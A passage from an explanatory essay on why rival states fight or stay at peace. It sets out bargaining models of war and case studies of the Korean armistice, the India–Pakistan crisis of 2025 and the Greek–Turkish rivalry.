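where T is the largest number of battles that the two sides' combined resources could pay for. If p is 0.3, the left side is about 1.004 when T is 12 and 0.92 when T is 11. Two sides with enough for twelve battles must therefore fight at least one before they can settle.

In practice, opponents may have to fight for longer. A threat to fight to the end is hard to believe when both sides know they would rather negotiate than carry it out. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that peace is possible only at certain points in a war, often when both sides are close to exhaustion. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

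Threats sustain the peace that follows, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev do not model how the two sides recover from the war. If they rebuilt, there would again be more to gain from a surprise attack, and the conditions that caused the first war could return. This might explain why some rivals fight, stop for a decade or two and fight again.

### Wars that enforce concessions

A state may also fight to force its opponent to keep making concessions. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) models an aggressive country that wants regular concessions from another country. Sometimes the other country cannot make one, perhaps because of opposition at home. The aggressive country sees only that the concession has not arrived, so it cannot tell whether the other country was unable or unwilling to make it.

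If the aggressive country excused every missed concession, the other would always claim to be unable to make concessions. The aggressive country must therefore sometimes go to war, knowing that it may be punishing an honest failure. At first it responds to a missed concession by demanding a larger one next time. After several failures in a row, the demands become so large that only the threat of war can enforce them, and if the other country misses the next concession too, the aggressive country goes to war. Because the failures may have been honest, it can try peace again afterwards.

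Yared's main example is the tribute that the Barbary states of North Africa demanded from the United States for the safe passage of its ships. The Americans missed payments, partly because their budget was small and Congress resisted, and the ruler of Tripoli asked for more. The war of 1801–1805 ended with some of the debt forgiven and peaceful relations restored. The Americans then missed more payments, and in 1815 they won a second war that ended the tribute system.

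In the model, temporary wars can keep recurring indefinitely only if both countries care enough about the future, war is very destructive, and concessions do fairly little harm to the country making them. Otherwise the two end up in permanent war. When war is very destructive, the threat of permanent war is frightening enough that the aggressive country never needs to carry it out. However, the result assumes that the two countries settle on the most efficient arrangement open to them, which bitter rivals may well fail to do.

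### Retaliation by mistake

In Yared's model, a country may use war to punish an innocent failure, but both countries understand the arrangement. Other conflicts may begin because one side mistakes a harmless act for an attack. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict* (2014) explains how such hostility can start, persist and then fade. In its model, members of two groups meet over many generations without knowing whether the other group is hostile by nature. They see recent behaviour but know little about how the conflict began.

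As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that the other group is hostile by nature, and a peaceful act looks hostile one time in ten. If the first act you see looks hostile, that chance rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71 percent, so you probably retaliate. If the other group is in fact peaceful, it retaliates in turn.

Twenty exchanges later, a hostile act is much weaker evidence about the other group's nature. One misreading is enough to start a conflict, so even two peaceful groups would by then have an 88 percent chance of being in one. Someone who sees a hostile act then should put the chance that the other group is hostile by nature at only about 22 percent. That makes a friendly gesture worth trying, and if the other group responds in kind, trust can return until the next misreading.

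The argument assumes that people don't know how the conflict started, so it may apply better to feuds between communities than to rivalries between states. States keep archives and teach their children about past wars, and a government that thinks it knows who fired first has less reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

### Leaders who gain from conflict

A ruling faction can benefit from a war that harms its country. Powell considers a faction that is more likely to stay in power after winning a war than after making a deal. Suppose the faction in power keeps 80 percent of the country's resources and must leave 20 percent to its domestic opponents. The ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power after a deal and a 90 percent chance after a victory. The country has a 60 percent chance of winning, and war destroys a tenth of what the two sides are fighting over.

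The country can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the prize from war, and its enemy would concede up to 0.64 to avoid one, so both could gain from a deal. But the ruling faction can expect to keep only half of whatever the country gets from a deal, since it may soon lose power. After a victory, it can expect to keep 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of what is left. The faction can therefore expect 0.54 × 0.74 = 0.40 of the prize from war. To match that, a deal would have to give the country 0.80, which is more than the enemy would concede. The domestic opposition could promise to compensate the faction for making peace, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in power.

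In Powell's model, defeat eliminates the country, and both factions get nothing. In a long rivalry, a leader may lose much less from defeat, which makes the gamble more attractive. Nasser stayed in office after Egypt lost the 1967 war. But defeat often ends leaders' careers. Argentina's military rulers fell from power after losing the Falklands War in 1982.

### How to tell the explanations apart

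A single war often fits several of these explanations. The timing of the fighting and what ends it are usually better evidence than what leaders say.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about strength | The result surprises at least one side, and a settlement follows once the balance is clear |
| Shifting power | The declining side attacks before a foreseeable change, such as an arms delivery, and rejects offers that nobody can guarantee |
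| Cost of staying armed | A side attacks while the balance is steady, aims to destroy its opponent and cuts its army after winning |
| Exhaustion | Fighting stops when both sides run short of resources and resumes after they recover |
| Enforcing concessions | Demands rise after missed concessions, war follows, and smaller demands resume afterwards |
| Mistaken retaliation | Hostility starts with an ambiguous incident and fades after a friendly gesture, without a change in the balance |
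| Leaders who gain | Fighting follows threats to a leader's position, and policy changes when the leader does |

The lead-up to the Second World War in Europe suggests that uncertainty alone does not always explain why opponents fight. Britain was unsure in the 1930s how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle to a settlement, learning more about his aims should have helped Britain find terms that would satisfy him. But Powell notes that British leaders became more willing to fight after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, because they now believed that his demands went beyond anything they would accept. Uncertainty still played a part, since Hitler hoped until the last days of August that Britain would stay out of a war over Poland, but it probably affected when the war began more than whether it did.

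## North and South Korea: an armistice that has lasted since 1953

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the Korean War without settling which government was the lawful ruler of Korea. The two states have never signed a peace treaty. Each came close to eliminating the other in 1950, and a second attempt has become harder since then.

### What prevents elimination

Both sides came out of the war with patrons. The United States signed a defence treaty with the South in October 1953 and still keeps about 28,500 troops there, so a Northern invasion would almost certainly mean war with the United States. China and the Soviet Union signed treaties with the North in 1961. The Soviet treaty lapsed in the 1990s, but Russia signed a new one in 2024. The North has in turn supplied Russia with large volumes of artillery shells for the war in Ukraine, as The Dong-Ilbo's *Pyongyang’s nuclear turn exposes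 limits of Seoul’s strategy* (2026) notes, and has sent troops.

Seoul's location also discourages an attack on the North. The city is less than 50 kilometres from the border, and about half of all South Koreans live in or around it. The North keeps long-range guns and rocket launchers within range, so it could kill many thousands of people in the first hours of a war, even if it went on to lose. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the North's reactor at Yongbyon, and its planners expected that a war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang for talks that led to a deal, so we don't know whether the threat of artillery fire alone would have prevented the strike.

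The North had survived for more than fifty years before it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so nuclear weapons cannot explain most of its survival. But they do give it a protection that no patron can withdraw. A 2022 law set out five conditions for using them, and many analysts think some of these allow a first strike. Since March 2026 the constitution has let Kim Jong-un, the North's leader, delegate nuclear command in a crisis, so killing him might not prevent retaliation.

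### The line and the buffer zone

The armistice drew a 248-kilometre Military Demarcation Line across the peninsula. Originally, 1,292 markers about 200 metres apart showed where it ran, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As North Korea hardens the DMZ* (2026). Each army withdrew two kilometres from the line, leaving a demilitarized zone (DMZ) four kilometres wide. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that signed the armistice, still investigates violations.

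The zone limits clashes mainly by putting distance between the two sides and giving them time to react. Most soldiers are too far apart to start shooting over an insult or a sudden movement, and a large force would have to cross open ground in view of the other side. When Northern soldiers cross the line, the South broadcasts a warning and then fires warning shots, so a lost patrol has a chance to turn back. The zone and the warnings do not stop artillery fire or infiltrators who are determined to cross.

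The armistice set no such boundary at sea. The United Nations Command later drew a Northern Limit Line in the Yellow Sea, which the North rejects, and the two navies fought near it in 1999, 2002 and 2009. These clashes suggest that the buffer on land helps prevent fighting, although valuable crab grounds also bring boats from both sides close together at sea.

### Four crises

On 21 January 1968, 31 Northern commandos sent to kill President Park Chung-hee came within a few hundred metres of the Blue House, his residence in Seoul. Police challenged them, and Southern forces killed nearly all of them over the following days. Two days after the raid, the North seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. Park wanted to retaliate, but President Johnson, who had half a million troops in Vietnam, did not want a second war in Asia. He sent an envoy to Seoul with a promise of more military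 aid, and Park held back. The Americans negotiated for eleven months to free the ship's crew.

In August 1976, American and South Korean soldiers were pruning a poplar that blocked the view between guard posts at Panmunjom, the truce village inside the DMZ. Northern soldiers attacked them and killed two American officers with axes. President Ford's advisers discussed military strikes, but he chose to have the tree cut down instead. Three days after the attack, engineers felled it while bombers flew overhead and an aircraft carrier waited offshore. Despite this large show of force, the North only had to leave the engineers alone to avoid a fight. It did, and its leader, Kim Il-sung, sent a message of regret.

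The South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in the Yellow Sea in March 2010, killing 46 sailors. In May, international investigators concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it, which the North denied. By then it was too late for immediate retaliation, and the South cut off most trade instead. That November the North shelled Yeonpyeong, a Southern island near the disputed sea boundary, and killed two marines and two civilians. Marines on the island fired back, but Southern jets already in the air did not attack. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, later wrote that Washington thought the South's first plans for retaliation were disproportionate and spent days arguing against them. In December the South repeated the firing exercise that had preceded the shelling, and the North did not respond.

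In August 2015 mines in the DMZ maimed two South Korean soldiers. The South blamed the North and began broadcasting propaganda across the border by loudspeaker for the first time in eleven years. The two armies exchanged fire on 20 August, and the North set a deadline for the broadcasts to stop. Senior officials then met at Panmunjom for most of three days, and each side made a concession that did not weaken it. The North expressed regret for the injuries without admitting that it had laid the mines, and the South switched off the loudspeakers.

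### What each side learned

Repeated crises usually make war more likely, but these did not lead to war. Van Jackson's *Rival Reputations* (2016) attributes this to what the United States and North Korea learned from each other's past conduct. The Americans seldom used force after a small attack, so the North learned that it could risk another. They also seldom threatened force unless they meant it, so the North took their threats seriously. The North made threats constantly. In March 2013 it threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack if the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions, but the Council imposed them and no attack followed. American officials got used to ignoring such threats, so real attacks surprised them.

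Jackson compares the *Pueblo* seizure, the shooting down of an American spy plane in 1969, the Panmunjom killings and the nuclear crisis of 1993–94. All four involved the United States and North Korea, with much the same balance of power, which rules out some other explanations for the differences between the cases. After Ford's show of force in 1976, relations between the two countries were fairly peaceful for about fifteen years, as we would expect from Jackson's argument.

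Other scholars doubt that reputation matters much. Jackson discusses Daryl Press, who studied several twentieth-century crises and found that leaders judged threats by the enemy's present strength and interests. Martin Weiser raises a narrower objection in Mount, Pinkston and Weiser's *A Roundtable Review of Van Jackson’s Rival Reputations* (2017). In 1967 the North sank a Southern vessel, and the United States threatened air attacks if it happened again. Diplomatic sources reported that Kim Il-sung then forbade anyone to open fire without his approval. Weiser counts this against Jackson, because the threat seems to have worked even though the sinking had gone unpunished. But it also fits Jackson's claim that the North believed the few threats the Americans made.

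The decline in North Korean attacks after 1976 mostly benefited Americans. North Korean agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Rangoon in 1983, and in 1987 they blew up a South Korean airliner, killing 115 people. The United States may have gained a reputation for defending its own soldiers but not for avenging its ally's citizens.

### Nuclear weapons and smaller attacks

The stability–instability paradox offers a more general explanation for such attacks. Glenn Snyder developed the idea in the 1960s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. If dread of nuclear war makes both sides confident that neither will start one, an attacker has less reason to fear that a border raid will escalate that far.

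The broad version of the paradox fits Korea well. The North could raid the South in the 1960s partly because both sides feared another war like the last one. The nuclear version fits badly, because the worst period of clashes with the Americans, from 1966 to 1976, ended thirty years before the North's first nuclear test.

Researchers have tested whether nuclear weapons deter war across many pairs of states, with conflicting results. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that when both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply but the two took more risks in smaller disputes. Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. Earlier work had implied that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an exaggeration that Bell and Miller (2013) traced to a computational error.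 They also accounted for how often each pair had fought before both states had the bomb, because states with dangerous enemies have more reason to build one. After these changes, nuclear pairs were neither significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs nor significantly more likely to clash on a small scale.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between pairs of states where only one has nuclear weapons. North and South Korea are such a pair, although the United States protects the South with its own arsenal. But Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, argues that the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden states depends heavily on including every pair of states in the analysis.

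Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object to that practice too. Their data include 13,813 pairs without nuclear weapons and only 44 in which both states have them, and 25 of the 44 never clashed. Most of the other pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, tell us little about what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith therefore used a method called synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison from a weighted average of other pairs. Their estimate of conflict between a non-nuclear India and Pakistan in any year is

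0.565 × (Egypt–Israel) + 0.324 × (Greece–Turkey) + 0.106 × (Nicaragua–Costa Rica) + 0.005 × (Chile–Argentina),

where each name stands for that pair's conflict score. The score runs from 0 to 6, depends on the force used and the number of deaths, and is averaged over five years. The method chooses the weights so that the artificial pair resembles the real one as closely as possible before 1990, when Bailo and Goldsmith consider that Pakistan became a nuclear power. After 1990 the real scores rise well above the artificial ones, as the paradox predicts. China and India show no such rise after 1988, and neither do North Korea and the United States after 2006.

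The score gives equal weight to every war with at least 1,000 deaths, so the 1999 fighting in Kashmir counts as much as the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed far more people. It therefore cannot show whether nuclear weapons made wars smaller, which is part of the paradox. The Korean test has only four years of data after 2006. It also covers clashes between North Korea and the United States, which excludes the deaths on the *Cheonan*, so it is a poor guide to whether nuclear weapons made the North bolder towards the South.

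States can also fight each other indirectly, through armed groups. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added these conflicts to the existing data and found them significantly more common between nuclear states. Studies that count only direct clashes may therefore have missed much of the violence the paradox predicts.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organizing the attack, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May, India struck what it suspected were terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two armies then attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery, according to *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (BASIC, 2026). The fighting stopped on 10 May after diplomacy, which the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) credits mainly to the United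 States.

India had retaliated with increasing force over the years. It mobilized its army after an attack in 2001 but did not invade. It sent soldiers across the dividing line in Kashmir in 2016, and in 2019 it bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory. Its 2025 strikes reached Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army. Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* treats this escalation as an example of the paradox, since both governments believe that their crises will not become nuclear.

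But the crisis only partly fits one influential version of the theory. Powell argued in 2015 that the risk of nuclear war keeps India from using its superior army and so frees the weaker but more determined Pakistan to make small attacks. In 2025 India used more force than it had in 2019, although far less than it could have. Nuclear weapons seem to have deterred an invasion but not air strikes deep inside Pakistan.

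Both sides may also have overestimated how safe this was. India hit Nur Khan, an air base just over a mile from the organization that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Christopher Clary, a political scientist quoted in BusinessWorld, warned that Pakistan may have found the strike more threatening than India intended. BASIC partly attributes restraint in past crises to "mutual confidence", each side's trust that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. A strike near a nuclear headquarters puts that trust at risk. South Korea's retaliation for Northern attacks has never approached this scale, perhaps because Seoul is so exposed to attack.

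### Two hostile states

In late December 2023 Kim Jong-un declared that the North and South were "two hostile states" and gave up reunification, which the North had officially sought since its founding. In April 2024 his soldiers began clearing land along the demarcation line, laying mines, and building fences and roads. The Korea Times' *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role* reports that the South's military expects the work to continue until about 2028.

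South Korea's military estimates that the North has laid some 960,000 mines since 2024, a figure the International Campaign to Ban Landmines told VOA it could not verify. The Demilitarized Zone already held an estimated 380,000 mines in 2020, some of them the South's. Minefields and anti-tank barriers would obstruct an invasion from either side, so they look more like preparations to defend the border than to cross it. The new roads are harder to interpret, because the North could also use them to move troops and heavy weapons forward.

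The North changed its constitution in March 2026. The new text drops every mention of reunification and describes the country as bordering "the Republic of Korea", the South's official name. Kim had wanted it to call the South the North's "primary foe", according to The Standard's *North Korea revises constitution to drop references to unification of Korean Peninsula*, but it does not. It also does not specify where the border runs.

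That has become hard to tell on the ground. Floods, landslides and erosion have left only about 250 of the 1,292 markers. The South's military and the United Nations Command use different reference lines in some places, and the North appears to have its own. Near Yeoncheon, satellite images from July 2026 seem to show 160 metres of a new Northern road on the Southern side, reaching at most 57 metres past the line. The company that analysed the images cautions that its measurement has a margin of error.

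Northern soldiers crossed the line 17 times in 2025, by the South's count. They crossed about 50 times in August and September 2026, and The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) reports about 40 more crossings in October and November. After a warning, some soldiers have come back with maps and binoculars to check where they were, and some have moved their work elsewhere. This suggests that the problem is at least partly an honest disagreement about where the line is. Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, insists that no soldier has ever crossed the border. That could be true if she means a border that only the North has drawn.

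On 21 September 2026 an explosion injured three Southern soldiers who were clearing a route to a suspected Northern minefield. The Straits Times' *DMZ blast exposes heightened dangers along North Korea-South Korea border* reports that the mines lay ten metres south of the line. Investigators from the South and the United Nations Command concluded that the North had planted the mines deliberately, but could not establish whether the North knew it was planting them on the Southern side. The North called the findings a fabrication and threatened "merciless" retaliation if the South took matching action.

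The incident resembled the one in 2015, but the South responded differently. It demanded an apology and kept its front-line units ready to fire, but in the weeks after the blast it did not restart the loudspeakers, although the conservative opposition wanted it to. This avoided the escalation of 2015. It also meant the South could not offer to stop the broadcasts in exchange for an expression of regret, as it had then, although such an offer is of little use while the North refuses to talk.

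### Safer, or only more permanent

The case for optimism is that two states can live side by side more easily than two governments that claim the same country. In The Korea Herald's *N. Korea removes 'unification' reference from constitution*, Lee Jung-chul, a political scientist at Seoul National University, sees a basis for peaceful coexistence in the new constitution, partly because it contains no hostile language about the South. He thinks the North may have left the border vague to avoid starting a new quarrel. The South's president, Lee Jae-myung, has made coexistence his main policy towards the North. If both governments gave up their claims to the whole peninsula, they would be left with a border dispute, which states can settle, as Peru and Ecuador did.

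Critics reply that the division could become permanent without becoming any safer. *Experts warn 2-state approach could make Korean division permanent* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports on a forum held in Seoul in November 2026. Kim Chun-sig, a former head of the South Korean state's unification research institute, argued there that peace depends on military stability and deterrence rather than on what the two sides call each other. Thae Yong-ho, a North Korean diplomat who defected in 2016, said that the North's policy entrenches hostility. The organizers had founded their group to oppose the two-state approach, so the panel was unlikely to be balanced. But Edward Howell, an Oxford researcher interviewed in Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026), also thinks the North now regards the South as a permanent enemy.

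The North has given up reunification, but it has not ruled out conquest. In January 2024 Kim also said that the North should occupy and annex the South if war broke out. The South's constitution still claims the entire peninsula. The South also faces the usual commitment problem, because the North has revised its constitution many times and the South cannot count on the new text to outlast a shift in power or a change of leader.

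For now, the change has probably made accidents more dangerous. A ceasefire line only has to keep two armies apart, so it can be a little vague. Once a government treats the same line as its national border, a few metres of hillside become a question of sovereignty. In October 2026 the North's foreign ministry promised a powerful response if even "a spark of fire" from the South went a millimetre past the border. Marking the line again could reduce this danger, and the two sides could do it without agreeing on anything larger. The South proposed talks about it in November 2025 and got no answer. Its unification minister repeated the offer in October 2026.

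## Greece and Turkey: a dispute held below war inside one alliance

Greece and Turkey have confronted each other for decades, but unlike the two Koreas they do not claim the same country. They once fought over large parts of each other's land, and in 1921 a Greek army came within about 80 kilometres of Ankara before the Turks drove it back. The Treaty of Lausanne settled most of the border in 1923, and an accompanying agreement uprooted well over a million people, which left few Greeks in Turkey or Turks in Greece for either government to claim. Heraclides (2011), in *The Essence of the Greek-Turkish Rivalry*, notes that both governments have denied any designs on the other's territory since 1929, and sees little reason to doubt them.

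Their conduct mostly supports this. Turkey has about eight times as many people as Greece, and in the summer of 1974 the Greek government was collapsing while Turkish troops were winning in Cyprus. Turkey took the north of the island and stopped there. An attempt to conquer Greece itself would probably have failed, so Greece's survival alone is weak evidence about Turkish aims. But Turkey also didn't attack the Greek islands off its own coast, which were a more realistic target.

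### What they dispute

A state controls its territorial waters almost as fully as its land. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea allows these waters to extend up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast. Greece and Turkey each claim six in the Aegean, where many Greek islands lie close to the Turkish coast. If Greece claimed 12, its share of the Aegean would grow from roughly 40 to 70 percent, and ships from many Turkish ports would have to cross Greek waters to reach the Mediterranean. Greece says foreign ships would keep their right of passage.

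The continental shelf is the seabed beyond territorial waters, where only the coastal state may drill for oil and gas. Greece argues that its islands have a shelf like any other coast. Turkey, which has not joined the convention, argues that islands near its mainland should count for less, as Dnews' *Turkey Declares Marine Parks Around Contested Waters Near Greek Islands* explains. The hardest case is Kastellorizo, a small Greek island about two kilometres from Turkey and more than a hundred from Rhodes.

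Greece claims airspace out to ten miles from its coast, although its territorial waters stop at six. Turkey accepts only six, so Turkish jets fly through the four miles in between and Greek jets intercept them. Greece also wants military aircraft to file flight plans before they enter the larger region where Athens manages air traffic, and Turkey refuses, according to Європейська правда's *Греція звинуватила Туреччину в порушенні її повітряного простору літаками та дронами* (2026). In one such encounter in 2006, a Greek and a Turkish fighter collided near Karpathos and the Greek pilot died, but both governments quickly agreed not to let the accident escalate.

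Treaties of 1923 and 1947 gave Greece several eastern islands on condition that it kept them largely free of troops. Greece has stationed forces there anyway, citing its right to self-defence. Turkey calls this a breach, but it has kept an army on the opposite shore since 1975. The two countries also disagree about who owns some uninhabited rocks.

The dispute over Cyprus, an independent state with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority, is the only one of these in which large numbers of people have died since the 1920s. It also ended the friendship Greece and Turkey had in the early Cold War, when they joined NATO together in 1952.

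### Five crises

In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus by Greeks who wanted to unite the island with Greece. The American envoy, Joseph Sisco, tried and failed to stop Turkey from invading. Greece mobilized so chaotically that its military rulers gave up power within days. Turkey attacked again in August and took more than a third of the island. The new Greek prime minister, Konstantinos Karamanlis, judged Cyprus too far away to defend and did not go to war. He pulled Greece out of NATO's military command, which it rejoined in 1980. Greek and Turkish soldiers had fought on Cyprus, but the fighting did not spread to the Aegean or the land border.

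In August 1976 Turkey sent a research ship, *Sismik I*, to survey disputed seabed. Greek opposition leader Andreas Papandreou wanted the navy to sink it. Prime Minister Konstantinos Karamanlis went to the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice instead. The Council urged both sides to negotiate, and the court later ruled that it had no jurisdiction. In November 1976, in Bern, the two governments promised to do nothing regarding the continental shelf that might disrupt their talks.

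In March 1987 a quarrel over plans to drill for oil near the Greek island of Thasos led Turkey to announce that *Sismik I* would explore disputed waters with a naval escort. Papandreou, by then prime minister, put Greek forces on alert and threatened to stop the ship. NATO's secretary general, Lord Carrington, offered to mediate. The Turkish prime minister, Turgut Özal, then said the ship would stay out of disputed waters as long as Greece did not drill there, which was roughly what both countries had promised in Bern.

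The 1996 crisis began when a Turkish cargo ship ran aground on one of two islets that Greeks call Imia and Turks call Kardak. A Greek mayor planted a flag there, Turkish journalists replaced it with their own, and Greek commandos landed. On the night of 30–31 January Turkish commandos took the second islet, a few hundred metres from the first. Three Greek officers died when their helicopter crashed. President Clinton and his envoy Richard Holbrooke telephoned both governments through the night, and by morning both had agreed to remove their troops, ships and flags.

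In July 2020 Germany persuaded Turkey to postpone a survey of disputed waters near Kastellorizo. The Turkish survey ship *Oruç Reis* sailed there in August with a naval escort, and a Greek and a Turkish frigate collided. Germany continued to mediate, and in October NATO set up a hotline between the two militaries to prevent accidents. Turkey brought the ship back to port in late November, shortly before European Union leaders met to consider sanctions, and the two governments resumed talks in January 2021.

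The four Aegean crises ended when both sides returned to roughly the earlier situation without settling who owned the disputed seabed or islets. Withdrawing was fairly easy because nobody lives there, so both sides lost only some prestige. But Turkish troops are still in northern Cyprus, where withdrawal would have meant leaving Turkish Cypriots to a government they feared.

### What the alliance contributes

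Sert and Travlos (2018), in *Making a Case over Greco-Turkish Rivalry*, explain why a patron shared by two rivals has reason to restrain them. A war between them would damage the patron's standing and force it to choose a side. The patron can refuse them weapons or threaten to abandon the side that goes too far. But Sert and Travlos expect this restraint to weaken when the patron is in a conflict of its own. Before 1913, for instance, Russia found it harder to restrain Serbia and Bulgaria whenever it was in a serious dispute with Austria.

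The failure in Cyprus fits this argument loosely, because Washington was distracted by the Watergate scandal rather than by a rival. President Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, five days before the second Turkish attack. In 1996 American officials were paying close attention, and they needed only a night of telephone calls to end the crisis.

NATO has less power over its members than the United States does. The alliance decides by consensus, so Greece or Turkey can block any decision against it, and the treaty does not say what the other members should do if one ally attacks another. NATO can still offer mediators, hotlines and regular meetings between Greek and Turkish officers who might otherwise have no direct contact.

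The alliance may also have made the rivalry worse. Ronald Krebs argued in *Perverse Institutionalism* (1999) that NATO's protection from the Soviet Union freed both countries to concentrate on each other, and that allied weapons gave them more means to pursue their rivalry. The timing partly supports him, since relations broke down in the mid-1950s, soon after they joined. But the quarrel over Cyprus also began then, and it would probably have divided them even without the alliance.

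Pejković (2025) gives the alliance a smaller role. He attributes the course of the crises since 1974 to how close each government thought it was to the United States and the European Union, to domestic politics, and to miscommunication and chance. Chance certainly mattered in 1996. The crisis that year began with a navigation error, and a helicopter crash could have made it much worse.

### A cause of war announced in advance

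In June 1995, days after the Greek parliament ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Turkish parliament declared that it would be cause for war if Greece extended its territorial waters in the Aegean to 12 miles. The declaration still stands, and Greece still claims six miles there. In 2021 Greece extended its waters to 12 miles in the Ionian Sea, on the side facing Italy, and no crisis followed.

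Greece can easily obey Turkey's threat because the forbidden act is clear. A government cannot extend its territorial waters by accident, the way a patrol can stray across a border, as North Korean soldiers may have done. Greece would have to pass a measure in public, and both sides would know at once. Greece can also safely assert its claim as long as it does not act on it. In September 2026 its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, again called the extension an "inalienable right". Turkey's parliament voted for the threat, which makes it embarrassing to abandon, so Greek leaders have reason to take it seriously.

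We can't be sure that the threat is what holds Greece back. A Greek government might also hesitate because the United States and other naval powers want open sea in the Aegean. The threat also covers only one act, and both countries have kept up the contest in other ways, with flights, surveys and, more recently, nature reserves.

### The "managed tension" model

*Rationality and Rivalry* (Özkaya and Izgi, 2025) uses game theory to explain why the dispute stays short of war. Its model has two interchangeable players, Country 1 and Country 2. Country 1 moves first, and Country 2 sees the move and replies. Each can choose a passive, passive-aggressive or aggressive move. A passive move might be a speech about extending territorial waters. A passive-aggressive move might be sending a survey ship or harassing fishermen. An aggressive move openly changes the situation, for example by extending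 the waters or putting troops on a disputed island.

Payoffs run from −2 to 2. If both countries are passive, each gets 0. If one is aggressive and the other passive, the aggressor gets 2 and the other −1. Özkaya and Izgi solve the game by finding Country 2's best reply to each opening move by Country 1, then finding which opening gives Country 1 the highest payoff given those replies.

| Country 1 opens with | Country 2's best reply | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
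|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Aggressive | −1 | 2 |
| Passive-aggressive | Passive-aggressive | 1 | 1 |
| Aggressive | Passive-aggressive | −2 | 1 |

Country 1 therefore opens with a passive-aggressive move, and Country 2 responds with one of its own. Özkaya and Izgi call the result "managed tension". They compare it with incidents such as one in July 2024, when the Turkish coast guard reported that a Greek patrol boat had damaged a Turkish fishing vessel.

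The result depends almost entirely on the payoffs, which Özkaya and Izgi inferred from how the two countries had behaved before. A model built this way will tend to reproduce that behaviour, so the match is weak evidence that the model is right. One crucial assumption is that both countries prefer mutual harassment, worth 1 to each, to mutual passivity, worth 0. If mutual passivity were worth 3 to each, Country 2 would respond passively to a passive opening, and both countries would stay passive.

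The model also leaves out accidents. If each round of harassment carried a 1 percent chance of a war with a payoff of −100 for each side, the expected payoff would fall from 1 to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly less than each side would get if both stayed passive. The game is also played only once, and it omits domestic politics and outside powers, which Özkaya and Izgi suggest adding in later work. So although they mention NATO as a reason for restraint, the model cannot show whether membership matters.

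The model's payoff for aggression is also doubtful. A country that acts aggressively and meets a limited response gets −2, the worst possible result. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Greece held back from war and the United States Congress cut off arms to Turkey for about three years, but Turkey still controls the north of the island more than fifty years later.

### Arms build-ups and disputes

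On 17 August 2020, five days after the frigates collided, *The Greek-Turkish Interstate Rivalry and the likelihood of War* (Travlos, 2020) described a war between the two countries as "over-determined" because so many of the factors that researchers associate with war were present. No war has followed in the six years since. This suggests that those factors leave out something that restrains the two countries, though Travlos may still have been right about the risk.

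An arms race is one of the usual dangers of a rivalry. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2023), in *Breaking the Stalemate in the Study of the Relationship of Mutual Military Buildups*, looked for build-ups, periods when spending per soldier grew unusually fast in both countries. Of the 28 militarized disputes they counted between 1957 and 2016, 23 began during a build-up when they grouped the years in threes, and 18 when they grouped them in fives.

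Chance could account for much of this overlap, because build-ups covered 39 of the 60 years by one method and 31 by the other. If disputes had started at random, about 18 and 14 of them would have begun during build-ups. With total military spending instead of spending per soldier, 13 or 14 disputes began during build-ups, compared with 12 or 13 expected by chance. A dispute can also cause a build-up, and Turkey had other enemies to arm against. Nioutsikos and his colleagues accept that their figures cannot show why either country was arming, and they use the term "arms race" only when competition with the other side is known to be the reason.

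Before the First World War, the Ottoman Empire ordered two modern battleships that would arrive before Greece's own new ships. Greek leaders seriously considered attacking first, which is the preventive-war problem in its simplest form. Then the world war began and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. Since 1957, by contrast, heavy military spending has become so normal that purchases that would once have caused a crisis now seldom do.

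### National stories and two thaws

Heraclides argues that the disputes at sea are the smaller part of the problem. Greek schoolbooks and politicians have long described four centuries of Ottoman rule as a "yoke", while the Turkish version is that the rule was tolerant and Greeks flourished under it. He writes that most Greeks believe Turkey wants to seize their eastern islands, and many Turks believe Greece still pursues the "Great Idea", its old plan to absorb Ottoman lands, now by legal means. Each side therefore sees a plot behind arguments about the seabed, and any leader who compromises risks looking like a traitor.

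This could explain why harassment is more rewarding than quiet, which Özkaya and Izgi simply assume. It explains the timing less well. The two countries were on good terms in the 1930s, within a decade of a brutal war, and again from 1945 to 1954. Heraclides also reports that they roughly agreed on the principles of an Aegean settlement in 1975–81 and in 2002–03. Hostile stories did not prevent this, although they may have made the final concessions too dangerous at home.

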